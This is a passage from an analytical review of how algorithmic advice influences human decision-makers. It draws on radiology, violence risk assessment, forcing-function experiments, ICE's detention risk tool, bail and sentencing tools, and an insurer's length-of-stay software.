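For the list, adherence means giving the top diagnosis. The lower figure in each range is for cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was right, and the higher figure is for cases where both were wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

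Radiologists who saw the list were therefore more than twice as likely to give GPT-4's wrong diagnosis as those who saw a single diagnosis. But this comparison uses very few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong for five patients when it gave one diagnosis and for seven when it gave a list. These were not all the same patients, and some of GPT-4's mistakes may have been more tempting than others. The adherence rates also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without help.

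Spitzer and colleagues tried to allow for differences in GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether its diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists with the list still did worse than those with step-by-step reasoning. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the two groups did about equally well, with 96 and 94 per cent of diagnoses right. Part of the list's apparent disadvantage may therefore come from GPT-4 giving worse answers when it had to produce a list.

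The study suggests that showing several options isn't enough to stop people from fixating on one. GPT-4 ranked its list, so the first item was still in effect a recommendation. That item was wrong in seven cases. In three of them, the right diagnosis was further down the list and a radiologist could have chosen it. In the other four, it wasn't on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, which makes doctors less likely to consider other diagnoses.

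The study did not test Miller's proposal. Its list gave a short justification for each diagnosis, but Miller would also show the evidence against it and let the doctor choose what to examine. An unranked list with evidence on both sides might work better, but no group in the study saw one. The best results came from a recommendation with detailed reasons, the kind of output Miller wants to replace. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. The evidence for this is mixed, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

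### Ranking the options again

Miller has since co-written a proposal that brings ranking into evaluative AI. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) define the task of evaluative AI as ranking all the hypotheses by how plausible the evidence makes them. They propose replacing the weight of evidence with a network of arguments, in which each has a starting weight between 0 and 1 and can support or attack others. The software calculates each argument's final strength from its starting weight and the strength of the arguments for and against it.

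A network can represent chains of reasoning that a single list of weights leaves out. In Yin and colleagues' example, symptoms such as a cough support or count against diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, and those diagnoses support or count against treatments. A doctor who thinks the software gives the cough too much weight can reduce it, or add an argument of her own, and see whether the ranking changes. With suitable formulas, new evidence for a treatment will never lower its rank. Yin and colleagues don't know whether existing formulas also prevent a tiny change in one weight from reordering the whole list.

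They describe the ranking as the system's "preferences", not as a final decision, and they have not tested it with users. In 2023, Miller warned that giving a probability for every option might make people fixate on the most likely one, and a ranking carries the same risk. A ranking of treatments is also closer to a recommendation than a ranking of diagnoses, because its top item is something to do. In the example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie for first place with a strength of 0.40, so the doctor has to choose between them. If antivirals had scored 0.41, the screen would have listed them first.

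## Asking the decision-maker questions

A doctor who reads a ranked list of treatments sees an answer before she has worked out her own. Questions can prompt her to form her own answer first. A form can use questions to structure her assessment. Software can ask for her answer before it displays the algorithm's, or ask her to examine a claim instead of telling her whether it is true. Researchers have studied structured assessments far more than software that asks users questions.

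### Rating the items, then judging the risk

Courts and hospitals often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how likely a prisoner or patient is to become violent. The assessor can use an *actuarial* tool, in which a formula turns the answers to set questions into a score, as in Kentucky's checklist. In *structured professional judgement*, the assessor still answers all the set questions, but then decides for herself, without a formula, whether the risk is low, moderate or high.

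A widely used example is the Historical, Clinical, Risk Management-20 (HCR-20). Ten of its items cover the person's past, five cover his recent mental state, and five cover the situation he will face after the assessment. In *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*, a study of offenders with psychosis, assessors scored each item 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present, and 2 if present. Totals can range from 0 to 40, but no total requires the assessor to choose a particular risk level.

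Suppose two patients each have ratings that add up to 20. One has been violent only when drunk, and is moving to a supervised hostel that bans alcohol. The other has been violent towards his brother, and is about to move in with him. An actuarial tool that added these ratings would put both men at the same risk level, but an assessor using the HCR-20 can call the first man's risk low and the second man's high. The tool's developers want her to work out what caused each man's violence. *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores* (Chevalier, 2017) quotes the manual's phrase for this, to "tell a story about an individual". In the current version, she also rates how relevant each item is to that explanation.

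With this approach, judgement may make a good score less accurate. Formulas have generally predicted behaviour better than clinicians who use no structure. In a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgements, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) found that total scores on risk tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgements did. Because that result concerns totals, it doesn't show whether assessors who rate the items and then set the total aside also predict better than unstructured judgement.

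Reviews that compare structured judgement with actuarial tools disagree slightly. Chevalier describes one on sexual violence, in which actuarial tools separated reoffenders from others by 0.67 standard deviations. The summed items of a structured tool, the SVR-20, did about as well (0.66), but assessors' final judgements did worse (0.46). Another review, covering violence more broadly, found structured tools at least as accurate as actuarial ones. But it averaged the totals with the final judgements, so the comparison can't show what the judgement contributed.

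Much of the research on the HCR-20 has the same problem. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* reports that 92 per cent of 191 studies of the tool's second version used scores that researchers calculated by adding up the items. Those studies tested the HCR-20 as though it were an actuarial tool.

### Whether the sum returns as a hidden rule

Chevalier collected 69 samples, of 10,871 people in all, for which she could compare the sum of the items with the assessor's final judgement. The samples covered the HCR-20 and similar tools for teenagers, sexual offenders and violent partners. She measured how often each method gave a higher risk rating to a person who later reoffended or became violent than to a person who did not, counting ties as half. The sum did this in 69.8 per cent of pairs and the final judgement in 70.1 per cent. The two differed significantly in only eight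 samples, when chance alone would produce three or four. The judgement was more accurate in five of the eight.

The SVR-20's poor result in the earlier review also looks less worrying, because the final judgement did slightly better than the total in all three SVR-20 samples that Chevalier analysed.

One explanation for the near-tie is that assessors add up the items in their heads and convert the sum into a level. They would then be back to using a formula, though nobody had adopted one. The totals and final judgements had an average correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even an assessor who followed a strict formula would not reach 1, because she has only three levels to choose from. If the totals followed a bell curve and she called the lowest third "low", the middle third "moderate" and the rest "high", the correlation would be about 0.89. The observed average is well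 below that, so most assessors were probably not applying such a formula.

The correlation varied from about 0.4 to 0.9 between samples. Some of the lowest figures came from the START, a tool on which assessors rate each item both as a strength and as a vulnerability. Chevalier's totals include only the vulnerabilities, while the final judgement is based on both, so a weaker correlation is expected. For the second version of the HCR-20, her correlations range from 0.68 to 0.89. The highest is what the strict formula would produce, but it doesn't prove that those assessors used one, because someone who thought carefully about the same 20 facts would also tend to see more risk where more of them were present. High agreement is therefore as ambiguous here as high adherence is in a bail court.

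Comparing people with the same total but different final judgements gives better evidence, and Chevalier could do this in 23 samples. Among people with equal totals, the odds of a bad outcome roughly doubled with each step up in the assessor's judgement (odds ratio 1.96, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.54 to 2.51). If 20 per cent of people with a given total and a "low" rating became violent, about 33 per cent of those with the same total and a "moderate" rating would. The total also predicted outcomes among people with the same final judgement, with ten extra points multiplying the odds by about 2.4.

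Assessors therefore knew something that the sum left out, even though their judgements were no more accurate overall. This can happen when two predictors are equally accurate but make different mistakes. For example, an assessor may notice that a patient's violence depended on drinking but give too little weight to his long record.

Both methods were less accurate in ordinary practice. In studies where staff used the ratings for real decisions about sentencing, release or treatment, totals ranked about 65 per cent of pairs correctly and judgements about 66 per cent. In studies where researchers did the rating, both ranked 71 per cent correctly. Busy staff may rate less carefully. A "high" rating may also have led to closer supervision, which prevented some of the violence and made a sound judgement look wrong.

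An institution's own procedures can also reintroduce a formula. Prison clinicians in the Australian state of Victoria first rate women on the HCR-20's ten historical items, using only their files. According to *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women incarcerated*, only those who score at least 8 out of 20 get the full assessment. The cut-off therefore determines whether a clinician exercises structured judgement in a woman's case. If she scores 7, the protocol ends before a clinician has asked about her present state of mind.

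### Answering before the algorithm

In an *answer-first* design, a judge reads the file, records her own estimate, sees the algorithm's estimate, and then decides whether to revise hers. She has to look for reasons before the algorithm's estimate can influence which ones she finds. She can also see where she and the algorithm disagree.

Her first answer can become an anchor, though. Suppose she thinks a defendant has a 20 per cent risk of rearrest and the algorithm's estimate is 50 per cent. If she would normally move 60 per cent of the way towards the algorithm's estimate, she ends at 38 per cent. If giving her own estimate first makes her move only 30 per cent of the way, she ends at 29 per cent. Her final estimate is then better if her own was more accurate than the algorithm's, and worse if it was less accurate.

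Evidence is mixed on whether people assess risk better when they answer before seeing an algorithm's output. In an online experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants read about a defendant's charge, criminal history and demographics, then estimated the probability of rearrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw the algorithm's output along with the question, while the other had to answer first and could revise after seeing it. As Guo and colleagues recount, the experiment found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in the rates of false alarms and missed rearrests. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion may need re-examining, because the best score a perfectly rational person could have achieved differed between the groups. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite an earlier study by Green and Chen in which people did make better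 decisions when they answered first.

Fogliato and colleagues also found that participants' probabilities didn't translate consistently into their yes-or-no predictions. A judge who writes "40 per cent" on an answer-first form has committed herself to an estimate but not to release or detention, so the algorithm's recommendation could still determine which she chooses.

### Interfaces that force thought

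Answering first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before confirming a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether such steps stop people from following an AI's bad advice.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each meal, had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of meals. Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these designs also included a note when the AI was uncertain. The forcing designs made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds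 for it. Each person used two randomly chosen designs.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| How complex the system seemed (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64 to 48 per cent. Much of the advice's influence remained, since people without an AI got the same meals right far more often. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over using a button or a delay.

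Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also became a little more likely to reject good advice. By a rough calculation from the averages, people who saw the suggestion at once would make about 23 mistakes in 100 meals where the AI was wrong and 21 where it was right. With a forcing design, they would make about 18 and 25. If the AI had been right about 90 meals instead of 75 and people had responded in the same way, the forcing designs would have produced more mistakes in total, about 37 compared with 34. Always accepting the AI's choice would have produced 10. Chance may explain some of these small differences, but, as with flags and commands, the better design depends on how often the algorithm is right.

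Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long people took with each design. The enforced wait alone delayed the AI's help by six and a half minutes over a block of 13 meals, and the study took people 15 minutes on average. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but not more mentally demanding. They also gave these designs lower ratings for trust and liking, but those differences could be due to chance.

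Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. They point out that the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system least. Another possible explanation is that people trust an AI less after catching its mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the same idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

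Forcing designs may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by their *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing designs raised the share of answers that named both the best ingredient to remove and the best replacement from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the others, the share rose only from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not significant. But the two groups improved almost equally at identifying the ingredient to remove, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent respectively. A significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ, so the evidence for unequal benefits is weaker than the paper's summary implies. The people who enjoyed thinking also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while the others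 were indifferent.

### Explanations phrased as questions

Software can give people the material for an answer and let them finish the reasoning, whereas a forcing design delays the algorithm's answer or makes people ask for it. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) turn a conventional explanation, "The patient has the flu because of a headache," into a question, "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the ..." The question still mentions the headache and the flu, but the doctor has to judge whether one supports the other.

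*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this format with 204 people, who judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got questions from an AI, some got stated explanations, and some got no feedback. Those who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* reproduces an example from the interface, about equality of opportunity.

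Questions did better than explanations even though the AI was always right, so anyone in the explanation group who had accepted its every verdict would have made no mistakes. People evidently don't accept every correct explanation, and may be more easily convinced by a flaw they have found themselves. Like Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, this one can't show whether the format protects people from bad advice, because the AI never gave any.

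Asking a question could also help people spot flawed statements by making them suspicious, since people often ask "Does it follow?" when they think it doesn't. If the wording made people doubt every statement, they would catch more bad arguments but also reject more good ones. A fair test of the format therefore needs to count both kinds of mistake, as Benk and Miller did with their word puzzles. Microsoft recommends AI-framed questions to designers, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with the system's actual users.

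Language models could produce such questions for any case, but Fischer and colleagues advise against this because the questions might be irrelevant or unreliable. They prefer that researchers write the questions with experts in the field, and they offer ten types to choose from. One type is about the algorithm's behaviour. For instance, if a model changes its advice at age 50 and the patient is 48, the software could ask whether the doctor wants to reconsider. Another type is about what could change, such as whether the patient could stop smoking before surgery.

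Fischer and colleagues discussed these types of questions with an orthopaedic surgeon, an orthopaedic researcher and three education researchers, who thought the types would be useful. Fischer and colleagues did not test whether the questions improve decisions, and most of the supporting studies they cite come from teaching. They also argue that accuracy is too narrow a measure, and that researchers should also look at people's reasoning, confidence and satisfaction. But confidence is a risky substitute for accuracy. In a study they cite, doctors who saw evidence for and against a diagnosis felt surer of their decisions and valued the chance to reflect, but their accuracy barely improved.

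### Questions that lead

A question can push someone towards an answer as effectively as a recommendation. "Have you considered that he has missed two hearings?" pushes a judge towards setting bail, while "Would a reminder be enough to bring him back?" pushes her towards releasing the defendant. Fischer and colleagues accept that questions may steer people towards a bad decision. Having experts write the questions removes some careless wording, but it also gives those experts influence over every later case.

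Even when the wording is neutral, the list of questions determines which facts the person looks for. An assessor who has to rate 20 risk factors will finish with a file full of information about risk. The START covers strengths as well as risks, so a supportive family can appear in the file beside a history of drug use. Neither list uses a formula for the final judgement, but two equally careful assessors could reach different conclusions about the same patient because they answered different questions.

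One of the orthopaedic specialists pointed out to Fischer and colleagues that software that builds its questions from data can't easily ask about a fact missing from its dataset, such as a defendant's stay in hospital on the day of his hearing. Fischer and colleagues suggest adding general questions about whether the decision-maker has considered everything relevant. In principle, these questions cover such missing facts, but a busy judge can answer "yes" without thinking.

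The timing of a question also conveys information. If software shows "Are you sure?" only when a doctor disagrees with the algorithm, she will soon learn that the question means the algorithm disagrees with her. The extra question also makes agreeing with the algorithm the default. The software could avoid this by showing the same question in every case. That would take more of her time, but it might catch cases in which both she and the algorithm are wrong.

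## How overrides, supervisors and law turn advice into a rule

A question that appears only when a doctor disagrees with the algorithm makes disagreeing slightly more work than agreeing. Institutions can also discourage overrides of any output by requiring written reasons, giving a supervisor the final decision, setting what happens if nobody acts, or counting overrides against the employees who make them. Such procedures can make even a prediction with no recommendation attached as hard to reject as an order. Without them, officials may ignore a recommendation even when a legislature has written it into law.

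### The price of disagreeing

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains migrants while the government decides whether to deport them. The law makes some of this detention compulsory. In other cases, ICE can release the person, set a bond they must pay to leave, or detain them without bond. Since January 2013, staff across the country have consulted the Risk Classification Assessment. Evans and Koulish (2020, *Manipulating Risk*) obtained its scoring rules through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The tool rates a person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. Each pair of ratings originally led to one of four results: release, detention with a chance of bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which left the choice open.

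An officer who agrees with the recommendation only has to record her agreement, but one who disagrees must give reasons. A supervisor then makes the final decision, and must write an explanation if he departs from the recommendation. He doesn't have to look at the facts behind it. If the tool's result is "supervisor to determine", he can make any decision without explaining it.

A small model shows how these rules can suppress overrides. Suppose the tool recommends detention and an officer thinks the migrant should go home. Let *b* be the value she places on getting him released, *e* the effort and risk of disagreeing, and *r* the probability that her supervisor will reverse her. She overrides the tool when

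*(1 − r) × b > e.*

With *b* = 4 and *e* = 1, the officer overrides the tool as long as the chance of reversal is below 75 per cent. If supervisors reverse 80 per cent of overrides, she stops overriding. The office's files will then contain almost no overrides and almost no reversals, and a reader could easily conclude that officers agree with the tool.

Asking an officer to explain why she disagrees with the algorithm may discourage disagreement, but it can also help her discover that she has no good reasons for it. If only disagreement needs a reason, though, nobody notices careless agreement. An agency that wanted officers to decide carefully whether they agree or disagree could ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases.

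### Changing the tool to suit its users

ICE's tool was meant to strongly discourage officers from detaining low-risk people, according to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, call it a "nudge" because officers who wanted a harsher outcome than it recommended had to explain why.

Evans and Koulish report that supervisors were overriding 25 per cent of the tool's recommendations in February 2013. The tool recommended detention without bond for 47 per cent of people, but supervisors imposed it on 76 per cent. Local habits explain part of the difference. Some offices detained everybody with a drink-driving charge, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE told its staff that the tool did not replace local policy on bond.

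ICE responded by changing the scores. In a January 2014 memo, it told field offices that the new version would fit the decisions staff were already making, so supervisors would need fewer overrides. Luis, an invented migrant, has a low risk of absconding and one drug-possession offence from three years ago. Under the old rules, the offence scored 2 points and anyone with up to 4 points counted as a low danger to the public, so the tool recommended releasing him. The new rules gave the same offence 4 points and lowered the limit for "low" to 3. Luis became a medium danger, and his result changed to "supervisor to determine".

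If supervisors detained 60 of every 100 people like Luis both before and after the change, their overrides fell from 60 to none, and they no longer had to explain any of those detentions. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based the new scores on what released migrants did. The override rate can therefore fall because the tool was changed to fit its users' decisions, even if it has no influence on them.

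Some of the 2014 changes made the tool more lenient. It began to recommend release for people with a medium risk of absconding and a low danger rating, whose cases it had previously left to supervisors. ICE also gave more credit for family and community ties.

Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Officers disagreed more often with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ones. How often they disagreed also changed while the tool stayed the same. The rate fell from about 30 per cent of cases to just over 15 in the year after the 2012 election, and rose from about 4 per cent to almost 14 as the 2016 election approached. Officers had to write an explanation throughout, so that requirement alone can't explain these swings. Koulish and Calvo suggest that some officers used the explanations to express political opposition, since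 their union had endorsed Donald Trump.

In February 2015, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond. ICE also had it add 14 points for risk of absconding to anyone who had entered the country without permission since the start of 2014, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. Evans and Koulish argue that this replaced the measurement of risk with the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. A government may pursue recent arrivals first, but that doesn't make them more likely to miss a hearing.

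*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), a statement for a lawsuit against ICE, gives figures for the New York City office. The tool recommended bond in 21 per cent of cases there until 13 February 2015, and in none afterwards. Staff set a bond for 14 per cent of people in 2014 and 2 per cent in 2015. The loss of the bond recommendation may explain only part of this fall, because outright releases also fell, from 26 to 6 per cent, although the tool could still recommend release. The number of cases also halved, and ICE was probably arresting a different group of people under its new priorities.

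A migrant whom ICE detains without bond can ask an immigration judge to reconsider, if the law allows bond in his case. He has to request the hearing himself, often without a lawyer, and may wait weeks for it. Evans and Koulish add that neither he nor the judge sees the tool's result, so a scoring mistake can go unnoticed at the hearing. They found one such mistake in the software, which treated people who had violated a protection order as subject to mandatory detention when the law did not.

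### A tool that could no longer recommend release

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. It also made the tool refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025, *Journal of Law and Economics*) compares decisions just before and just after that date. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent.

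If officers had been deciding for themselves, they would have overridden many of the new detention recommendations, because the people they were assessing had not suddenly changed. But the override rate for detention recommendations rose only slightly, and supervisors offset part of that increase by reversing more of the officers' decisions to release.

Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. The same output format therefore had much more force when it recommended detention. A single adherence figure for both would have hidden this difference.

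The supervisors' reversals are the closest evidence here of an output working as a rule. An officer had read the file and decided on release, the tool recommended detention, and the supervisor sided with the tool. We don't know the supervisors' reasons. Some may have considered the migrant dangerous, and others may have been enforcing a policy regardless of whether they did.

Hausman's comparison assumes that nothing else changed at the same moment. The new administration's orders to detain more people dated from early 2017, so they can't easily explain a sudden fall in June. But other things changed in June besides the recommendation. According to NYCLU's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (2020), a brief by the New York Civil Liberties Union for detained migrants, ICE appears to have extended the 14 points for recent unlawful entry to everyone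 who had entered unlawfully, whatever the year. Someone who crossed the border in 1995 would have gone from 0 points to 14. ICE also emailed its offices to say that all of the tool's recommendations would now comply with the president's orders, and an officer could take that email as an instruction.

Hausman acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendations. Albright's Kentucky study could separate them because the predictions there stayed the same. The ICE study is good evidence that the changes together halved releases, but much weaker evidence about the effect of removing the recommendation alone.

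Hausman is mainly concerned that ICE made a major policy change by editing software, without telling the public. He compares this with the ordinary management of police officers, who also respond to what their superiors reward and record. An elected government is entitled to set priorities for its officers, and Schauer's defence of rules as a way to allocate power would support this up to a point. But the law requires ICE to decide these cases individually, based on flight risk and danger.

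### Low-risk detainees in New York

The table combines Hausman's counts of recommendations and final decisions for people in New York whom the tool rated low on both scales.

| Year | People | Tool recommended release | Released | Offered bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from 7 January) | 151 | 56 | 62 | 23 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 36 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 | 1 | 76% |
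| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 0 | 58% |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 33 | 3 | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 96% |

In his declaration, Hausman attributes the rise in detention to the change in the tool's recommendations. Judging by the table, the office seems to have become stricter before then. In 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 low-risk people, all of them before 6 June. The office released or offered bond to only 36 low-risk people all year, so it must have gone against the tool's advice and detained at least 112 of the 148, about three-quarters. Removing the recommendation in New York partly brought the software into line with what staff were already doing, as the new scores had in 2014.

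After the change, the tool rarely recommended detention for these people either. In 2018 it left 144 of the 163 to a supervisor, without a recommendation. Even if all five releases came from that group, supervisors detained 97 per cent of those 144 people. Something other than the tool's recommendation must therefore have been working as a rule in the office, and nobody had to write it down because the tool displayed "supervisor to determine".

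Lawyers for the detainees claimed that ICE had an unannounced "No-Release Policy". ICE denied this and said its officers used their discretion in each case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein found in 2020 that the detainees were likely to prove the policy existed. He ordered the ICE office to stop using practices stricter than those before June 2017.

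The office's response shows that requiring reasons can achieve little on its own. The office introduced a worksheet on which officers recorded why they had detained or released each person. NYCLU's brief quotes an ICE manager's testimony that "we didn't change any practices. We only added the worksheet." She also testified that nobody was assigned to review completed worksheets, and that the office was still using the modified tool. The brief presents one side's case, but these points come from ICE's own witness.

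Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that ICE settled the case that year without accepting the allegations. The detainees' lawyers returned to court in March 2025. According to Newsday, a judge found that the office had released 0.8 per cent of people and set a bond for 0.4 per cent since the settlement, and had made "no meaningful changes". ICE will be monitored until it complies, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement by the Bronx Defenders, one of the groups representing the detainees.

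### Judges without supervisors

A Kentucky judge could set money bail against the state's advice by saying only a couple of words, and no supervisor could reverse her. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examines the effects of the state's 2011 law in more than a million criminal cases. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the magazine that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

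Missed hearings and new arrests also increased, although only slightly more people left jail before trial. The American Constitution Society reports that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Albright found a large effect because she measured bail decisions in the first two years, for defendants whose recommendation had just changed. Stevenson followed the courts for longer and also looked at release itself. A recommendation can have a clear influence at first and lose it later if nothing in the procedure sustains it. This decline is hard to explain if judges followed the advice to protect themselves from blame, since the advice offered the same protection in 2016 as in 2011. Habit and fading attention explain the decline more easily, although judges may also have learned that nobody criticised them for departing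 from the advice.

Virginia's sentencing tool gave judges a different kind of recommendation. It identified candidates for diversion, the state's term for an alternative to prison or jail such as community supervision. Both states had adopted risk tools partly to reduce the number of people behind bars. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied both, and Hausman quotes their finding that Virginia judges overrode 57 per cent of recommendations for diversion and 27 per cent of recommendations against it.

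Judges diverted 43 of every 100 people the tool recommended for diversion and 27 of every 100 it did not. With 100 people in each group, that would be 70 diversions, compared with 100 if judges had always followed the tool. Most overrides made the outcome harsher (57, against 27 that made it more lenient), so the tool reduced imprisonment by less than its designers could have expected from its recommendations.

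The difference between 43 and 27 per cent is also roughly an upper limit on how much the recommendation influenced the average case. Part of the difference comes from people whom judges would have diverted anyway because they had short records. If judges without the tool would have diverted 38 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second, the tool changed only 5 decisions in 200. This limit assumes that judges without the tool would not have favoured the riskier group.

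ICE officers rejected most advice to release people but rarely rejected advice to detain them. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials rejected advice to detain so rarely, and suggests that judges override tools more often because they are independent. In the mid-Atlantic city studied by Angelova and colleagues, for example, judges rejected over half of the recommendations to detain. The ICE officers' supervisors, their union and from 2017 the president all favoured detention, however, so independence may matter mainly when an official would like to be more lenient than her superiors.

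Judges also have their own reasons to accept some scores and reject others. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, which examines how criminal-court judges use these tools, the sociologist Esthappan argues that judges worry about legitimacy, or whether people will accept their authority. A score can make a decision look objective, but it can also misrepresent a defendant so obviously that relying on it would make the judge look foolish. These concerns would help explain why the judges Esthappan studied used scores selectively.

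Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, also found that judges vary greatly in their use of risk assessments and disagree about whether to use them in sentencing. They blame this partly on a lack of rules. Other areas of law have detailed regulations on what an assessment must contain and how a court should review it, but criminal justice mostly does not.

### Predicted days of care as a staff target

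An employer can turn a prediction into a rule without changing what the software displays. The best-known alleged example is nH Predict, software from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. NaviHealth manages care after hospital for people in Medicare Advantage, the publicly funded private plans that cover many older Americans. The software compares a patient with similar past patients and predicts how many days the patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre.

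In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman, citing internal documents, reported in the health-news outlet STAT that naviHealth had set its staff a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, after an earlier target of 3 per cent. Former employees told the reporters that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides what the insurer will pay for. It describes the prediction as a guide for families and carers, and says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

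A target of 1 per cent leaves almost no room for judgement. If the software predicts a 20-day stay, the margin is a fifth of a day, so a target for each patient would mean ending every stay on the predicted day. A target for the average would be looser, but a case manager who gave one patient five extra days would have to take five days from others. Either way, the prediction of what patients usually need would become a recommended amount, with a penalty for missing it.

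Such a target would also make the software look accurate, because if staff end stays on the predicted day, the records will match its predictions. Anyone who used those records to test the software or train its next version would be measuring the target instead of the patients' needs.

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and that the software has an error rate of 90 per cent, which is the share of denials reversed on appeal. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, which would leave about 998 of every 1,000 denials unreviewed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be far below 90 per cent, though the appeals don't show that the unreviewed denials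 were right.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had denied 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. These figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict.

In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the families' claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The plan documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, and a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's criteria. The decision did not establish that any of the allegations were true.

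Evidence that stays usually matched the prediction wouldn't be enough to prove the families' case, because an accurate prediction would match many stays even if no case manager saw it. Better evidence would be patients whose coverage stopped on the predicted day although their notes recorded a need for more care, or a jump in matching stays when the target tightened from 3 to 1 per cent. Medicare's regulator told insurers in February 2024 that they may use software to help predict the length of a stay, but can't end care based on the prediction alone.

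### When a score may not be "determinative"

American courts have mostly tried to control how officials justify using an output. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sent to prison after seeing a high risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose calculations are secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the company had produced it.

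The court allowed judges to keep using such scores but limited how. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must include a warning about its weaknesses, including that it describes groups of offenders and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minorities. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge had said it would have been the same without the score.

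This test doesn't measure adherence or influence very well. Suppose a judge is leaning towards probation, sees "high risk" and chooses prison. If she cites the man's record and the seriousness of his offence, she has given independent reasons, even though the score changed the outcome. Another judge might decide on prison before seeing the score but mention only the score in her explanation. She would fail the test even though the score didn't influence her.

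Nobody can check the trial judge's statement that he would have given the same sentence without the score, and he may not have known whether it influenced him. Most participants in Englich's dice experiment also thought the number was irrelevant. Requiring other reasons still has some value because it rules out sentences supported only by the score.

### When others "draw strongly" on a score

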